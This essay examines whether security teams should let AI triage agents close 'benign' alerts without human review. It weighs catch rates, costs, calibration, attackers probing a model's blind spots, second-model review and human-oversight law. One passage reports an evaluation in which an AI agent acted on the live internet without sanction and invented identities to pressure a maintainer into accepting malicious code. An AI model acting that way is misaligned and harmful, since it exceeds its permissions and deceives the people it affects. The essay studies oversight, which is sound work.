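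Under a second scenario, auto-closure improves recall to 88%. That scenario assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, so reviewing its benign verdicts could not catch any missed attacks. Bono calls the combination of 80% precision and recall with a high share of attacks "pessimistic", but he also writes that the 80% closely matches Microsoft's own measurements on large random samples.

Analysts who saw the verdict missed far more of these attacks than the control group, so this way of reviewing works badly. But that supports hiding the verdict during the review just as much as it supports dropping the review.

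### What it costs to catch one attack

Suppose one benign verdict in 1,000 is wrong and a review takes one minute. Analysts who see the verdict catch 54% of the wrong ones, so they spend 1,000/0.54 = 1,852 minutes, about 31 hours, for each attack they catch. If the verdict is hidden and they catch 83%, as the control group did, they spend 1,000/0.83 = 1,205 minutes, about 20 hours.

When the verdict is hidden, analysts flag 35% of harmless emails instead of 14%. The table shows the downsides of hiding and showing the verdict at three error rates. The middle row uses Microsoft's numbers. If 11.8% of reported emails are malicious, as in Bono's random sample, and the agent has 80% precision and recall, one in 37 of its benign verdicts is wrong.

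| Wrong benign verdicts | Verdict shown: review time per attack caught | Verdict shown: false alarms per attack caught | Verdict hidden: review time per attack caught | Verdict hidden: false alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 31 hours | 259 | 20 hours | 421 |
| 1 in 37 | 69 minutes | 9 | 45 minutes | 15 |
| 1 in 20 | 37 minutes | 5 | 24 minutes | 8 |

If following up each of those false alarms takes ten minutes, the total at one error in 1,000 rises to 74 hours per attack caught with the verdict shown and 90 hours with it hidden, so hidden review now takes longer. It takes less time per attack only if each follow-up takes less than about four minutes. Hidden review still catches more attacks, which matters to a SOC that cares more about how many it misses than about the time spent on each one it catches.

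At a dollar a minute, the rate in the previous section's examples, reviewing with the verdict shown, including the ten-minute follow-ups, costs about $4,400 per attack caught when one verdict in 1,000 is wrong and about $86 when one in 20 is wrong. Catching an intrusion that leads to ransomware is easily worth $4,400. Catching a phishing email that an employee has already recognized and reported may not be, since by missing it the SOC mainly loses the chance to delete copies from other people's mailboxes. But at the error rate implied by Microsoft's figures, the cost is about $160, which makes auto-closing reported phishing harder to defend than it would be if only one verdict in 1,000 were wrong.

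These estimates of analyst time are probably too low for rare errors. The catch rates come from a queue in which one benign verdict in 20 was wrong, and analysts who see one error in 1,000 would probably catch a smaller share. The estimates also assume one minute per email, but the trial's analysts took 1.8 minutes with the verdict and 2.4 without. At that pace, the estimates for one error in 1,000 rise to 56 hours with the verdict and 48 without, so hiding it saves only 8 hours.

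### The economists' case for automating confident decisions

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reach a similar recommendation in a different way. They recruited 1,501 people online, asked each to judge whether 30 factual statements were true, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 90% of the statements that the AI rated 90% likely to be true were true, and anyone who copied the AI on those statements would be right about 90% of the time.

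Whether people did better than the AI depended on how sure it was. Participants got 62% right when its estimate was close to 50%, a clear improvement on the AI. They did worse than if they had copied it when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%. The best policy was to let the AI decide the confident cases and send people the rest, showing them its estimate.

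That policy had a predicted accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 73.5% when people judged everything with the AI's help, 73.3% when the AI decided alone, and 67.3% when people worked alone. Withholding the estimate on the cases sent to people lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. In a second experiment, the accuracy of every policy Agarwal and colleagues tested was within 1.6 points of the prediction. They also estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, even the best mixture would barely beat the AI alone.

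Moehring has suggested that automating high-confidence decisions and moving people to harder cases may work better than keeping a person nominally involved in everything. His suggestion is reported in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, a partly AI-written account of a discussion with Gérard Cachon.

The fact-checking result applies less well to triage than it seems to. Participants lost accuracy on cases where the AI was confident because they trusted their own judgment too much and overrode correct answers. In triage, overriding a correct benign verdict causes a needless investigation, but accepting a wrong one may let an intruder in, and accuracy counts both mistakes equally. If missing an attack is as bad as 50 false alarms, closing an alert without review makes sense only when the chance of an attack is below 1 in 51, about 2%. The fact-checking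 rule would automate a "false" answer when the probability that the claim is true is as high as 33%. The method of Agarwal and colleagues allows other objectives, so this difference is a reason to recalculate the threshold for triage, which would be much lower.

Calibration is the harder obstacle. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated the AI against 41,969 statements with known answers. A SOC has no comparable set of closed alerts with known true status, and it will not build one if it closes alerts automatically.

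### Closed alerts produce no correction

When software wrongly closes an alert, nothing in the queue reveals the mistake. Decisions that nobody revisits can last for years, as they have in detection rules. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for spotting attacks in logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular program or account. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only coverage of an attack technique as in rules that weren't.

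Dhananjeyan and Kumaran attribute the imbalance to the work involved. Whoever is bothered by the noise adds the exclusion, but removing it requires someone to find out why it is there and whether the reason still holds, and nobody has that job. Auto-closure has the same problem and is harder to audit, because an engineer can at least read an exclusion. The comparison is limited because people wrote these exclusions, so the problem predates AI, and because a public collection may not reflect how SOCs maintain their own copies.

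A supporter of auto-closure can reply that ordinary review also gives a poor correction signal. Each wrong benign verdict that an analyst approves is recorded as a confirmation, and in Elastic's design also as a precedent. A SOC could learn more by closing the alerts automatically and testing the closures separately. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes one such test, which injects synthetic attacks into a working SOC and measures how accurately its analysts identify the attacker and the victims. The test can compare, for example, two configurations that differ in how many irrelevant alerts they raise.

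That reply works only for a SOC that runs such tests. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, found that the field still lacks an auditable way to feed triage outcomes back into detection settings without gradually suppressing too much or creating blind spots that attackers control.

### Attackers can look for what the model calls benign

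Intruders gain most from exemptions they can predict. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that a program with no special privileges could meet 64.1% of the file-path exclusions they identified by choosing the right file name. They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers evaded nearly half of a set of widely used detection rules on a live company network. A language model's blind spots are not published in the same way, but an attacker can find them by trial and error, and if benign verdicts are closed automatically, nobody reviews the alerts from attempts that succeed.

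Reviewing benign verdicts is still useful, though less so because a cover story that deceives the model may also deceive the analyst, especially one who sees the verdict beside it. Suppose an intruder must take five steps, each of which raises an alert that the model wrongly calls benign. If analysts approve 46% of wrong benign verdicts and judge each alert independently, the chance that all five pass is 0.46⁵, or about 2%. If the software closes the alerts by itself, the chance is 100%. The real chance with review is higher than 2%, since an analyst who believes the first story will probably believe the next, but it should still be well below 100%.

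### Averages hide the expensive cases

Of the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues' improved triage system dismissed, 99.3% were harmless and seven were attacks. That high average can hide weakness on particular kinds of attack. The system caught 217 of the 220 alerts from automated probing of a website, but it dismissed all three alerts about scanning for running services and one of the two about an intruder gaining higher privileges. Tsegai and colleagues consider both groups too small to support a conclusion, so the results also don't justify confidence that the system handles such alerts well, including those about gaining privileges, the step a SOC would least like to miss.

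Benchmarks can correct for part of this. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, on the grounds that a false alarm wastes time but does no direct harm. But it counts every missed incident equally, so missing a port scan lowers the score as much as missing a stolen administrator account.

Average error rates can also miss failures on new kinds of attack. Canale trained a small triage model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Before this training, the model closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had never seen. Afterward, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. The SOC would not have seen this increase in an error rate measured on familiar attacks.

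Supporters can answer that these are arguments about where to apply auto-closure. A SOC could let the software close reported marketing emails and have people review every alert about privileges. That answer is sound, but it changes the proposal, because it would exempt alerts from review based on their type, not on the model's verdict as in Bono's protocol.

That answer is sound, but it changes the proposal from exempting alerts based on the model's verdict, as Bono's protocol would, to exempting them based on their type.

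### Three alternatives

A SOC that can't review every benign verdict can still review some of them. It might choose them at random, by risk, or on the advice of a second model.

With random selection, analysts judge a small share of the closed alerts without seeing the verdict. A 5% sample can catch at most 5% of the errors, so it is mainly useful for measuring the error rate, and it does this well only when the model is poor. If one benign verdict in 20 is wrong, a sample of 500 contains about 25 errors, and reviewers who catch 83% would find about 21. If one in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers would find no errors in two out of three such samples, and finding none in 500 alerts is compatible with an error rate as high as one in 140. Random selection also helps against attackers because they can't predict which alerts will be reviewed. If an intruder reuses a disguise on 50 alerts, a 5% sample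 would have an 88% chance of exposing it, provided that the disguise doesn't fool reviewers more often than the trial's emails did.

Selecting alerts by risk puts the effort where a miss would do the most harm. Canale's fuller pipeline does this by sending high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and an adaptive attacker removed none of the seven attacks it targeted from their queue. The pipeline found 61% of all attacks, or 57% on fresh simulated periods, and produced 5.8 false positives a day. It detected only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held out while tuning the system. A risk score reflects what its designers expected, so it protects least against unfamiliar attacks.

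In Intezer's data, as reported by The Hacker News, nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts marked low-severity or informational. On laptops and servers, the share was nearly 2%. About 99% of confirmed incidents therefore began as alerts of higher severity, though the article presents the data as a failure of review by severity. The article's estimate of 54 missed threats a year per organization does not follow from its numbers, because 1% of 450,000 annual alerts is 4,500. The 54 would be 1% of about 5,400 confirmed incidents, a total that the article doesn't give.

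Having a second model check verdicts is much cheaper than having a person do it. Tsegai and colleagues built a system in which agents challenge each other's verdicts. With GPT-4.1, it took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert. On the alerts used to develop it, the system caught 84 more attack alerts than the single-pass method, but it wrongly escalated about 12 harmless alerts, compared with one for the single-pass method.

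But a reviewing model can defer to a verdict much as a person does. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models pairs of program functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired, along with notes from a code-checking tool. They falsified some of the notes, either to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or to report an existing check as missing (a false alarm). Across eleven model configurations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy.

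A benign verdict is a kind of assurance, and DeepSeek's chat model disputed only 28% of false assurances, compared with 80% of false alarms. Its answers suggest that an alarm prompted it to look for the supposedly missing check, which it usually found, whereas an assurance led it to stop looking. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognize the error.

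Telling the model to be skeptical did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but on new functions the gain was only seven points, which could have been chance. Checking the claims in a separate request and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. In a test planned in advance, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy when given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A Qwen model gained six points, which was not statistically significant.

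For triage, this suggests giving the second model the alert and the logs without the first model's verdict, or having it check each reason separately. Liu and Gao studied code, where the model could check most claims against the text it was given. But a reason for closing an alert may depend on records that neither model has retrieved, and two models with similar training may make the same mistake.

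The next table compares the policies for 10,000 benign verdicts, ten of them wrong, at one minute per human review. The last two rows depend on assumptions that no SOC study has tested: that the riskiest 5% of alerts include four of the ten errors, and that a second model flags 2% of the alerts, including five of the errors.

| Policy | Analysts' review time | Attacks caught, of 10 | False alarms |
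|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 0 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Review everything, verdict shown | 167 hours | 5.4 | 1,399 |
| Review everything, verdict hidden | 167 hours | 8.3 | 3,497 |
| Random 5%, verdict hidden | 8 hours | 0.4 | 175 |
| Riskiest 5%, verdict hidden | 8 hours | 3.3 | 174 |
| Alerts flagged by a second model, verdict hidden | 3 hours | 4.2 | 68 |

If the assumptions are roughly right, targeted review catches more than half as many attacks as full review with the verdict shown, in about a twentieth of the time or less. It can't replace the random sample, though, because only the sample shows whether the targeting works. A SOC with limited hours would benefit from combining them and spending most of the time on the targeted alerts.

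Some alerts don't need an AI model. Elastic's own SOC closes well-understood false positives with fixed database queries and sends only the remaining alerts to its AI agents. A query gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can audit it. Each query is also a kind of exclusion, so someone still has to review the queries and remove those that no longer apply.

### Who answers for a closed alert

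Catching errors is only one reason to require an approval. An approval also attaches a person's name to the decision, even if that person approves everything, so the organization knows whom to ask and whom to blame after a breach.

Keeping a record doesn't require a person, since Microsoft's agent also logs its reasons for the alerts it closes alone. Approval adds a person's name to the record, which is useful only if it changes behavior or correctly identifies who made the decision that mattered. The evidence on behavior is discouraging. Kupfer and colleagues found that telling people they were responsible did not make them check an AI's output more thoroughly.

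Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The requirement legitimizes flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use. Green proposes that agencies justify the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting either. Applied to a SOC, his argument implies that a vendor or manager who cites an approval step as a safeguard should be able to state what share of wrong verdicts it catches.

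In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator nearest to the failure takes the blame despite having had little control over how the system behaved. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. An analyst with 400 verdicts to approve in 100 minutes is in a similar position. The case file names the analyst, but the manager who set the quota and the vendor who designed the one-click button had more influence on the outcome.

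Whatever its effect on catch rates, auto-closure would make responsibility clearer, since whoever turned it on and set the threshold made the decision. This assumes that the organization records who chose the setting and why, and it could just as easily blame "the AI".

The reply to Green and Elish is that a named approver can stop an action. ITWeb's *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*, a commentary from the security company Arctic Wolf, gives an example from a cybersecurity evaluation that the UK's AI Security Institute ran more than 100 times. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In one, it invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

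The example supports requiring approval when nothing happens without it. Code stays out of a project until the maintainer accepts it, so a suspicious or overworked maintainer can leave it alone. Likewise, a server stays connected until someone approves an agent's request to isolate it. With a benign verdict, an analyst has to start an investigation to prevent harm, while approval closes the alert with a click. The maintainer also examined the code without a trusted tool's verdict that it was safe. The case for a named approver is therefore much stronger for malicious verdicts that trigger actions than for benign verdicts that close alerts.

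### Does the EU AI Act require a human reviewer?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

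These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The category closest to a SOC's work is safety components used to operate critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure and the supply of electricity, gas and water. Recital 55 excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from that category. Recitals guide interpretation and are not binding like articles, but this one is clear. A tool that only triages security alerts most likely falls outside Article 14, even at a power company.

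Two kinds of product could still count as high-risk under the Act. One is a tool that also controls physical equipment or safety functions, because it would not serve cybersecurity alone. The other is a product that scores staff as insider threats, because the Act treats systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behavior as high-risk. Elastic's use of personnel records to judge a login is a much milder case, but it shows how triage can come close to evaluating employees.

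Even where Article 14 applies, it requires a system that people can oversee and override, not a person's approval of each output. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain remote biometric identification systems. A company could auto-close benign verdicts and still comply if competent staff monitored the system and could reverse its decisions. Regulators and courts would have to decide how little monitoring is enough. Other laws, contracts and insurance terms may impose their own requirements.

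### Breaches involving an AI verdict

No breach appears to have been publicly traced to an AI triage verdict, whether an analyst approved the verdict or software closed the alert on its own. This is only weak evidence that no such breach has happened, because triage agents are recent and companies seldom publish the history of individual alerts.

The breaches that writers cite involve failures other than analysts approving a wrong AI verdict. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the 3CX breach to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts, but at 3CX people dismissed a correct alarm. Wei and colleagues cite the breach of the retailer Target, where security products raised alerts that were lost among the noise. Both cases show that a missed alert can be expensive, and the Target case somewhat favors automation because the analysts had too many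 alerts.

Intezer's report comes closest to evidence of real compromises behind closed alerts. The company followed up 82,000 alerts with scans of the machines' live memory and found active infections behind 2,600 of them. In 51% of those cases, the security software on the machine had already marked the threat as "mitigated". That status differs from a benign verdict because the software had recognized the threat but wrongly reported that it had dealt with it. Intezer sells these scans, and its report doesn't identify any affected company or resulting breach.

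Intezer's remedy is more automation. Its product investigated all 25 million alerts in the report, passed fewer than 2% to a person, and reached the right verdict 98% of the time by the company's own measure. If that rate holds across the whole set, about 500,000 verdicts were wrong. The report doesn't separate these into false alarms and missed attacks, and a SOC would need that breakdown before letting the product close alerts without human review.
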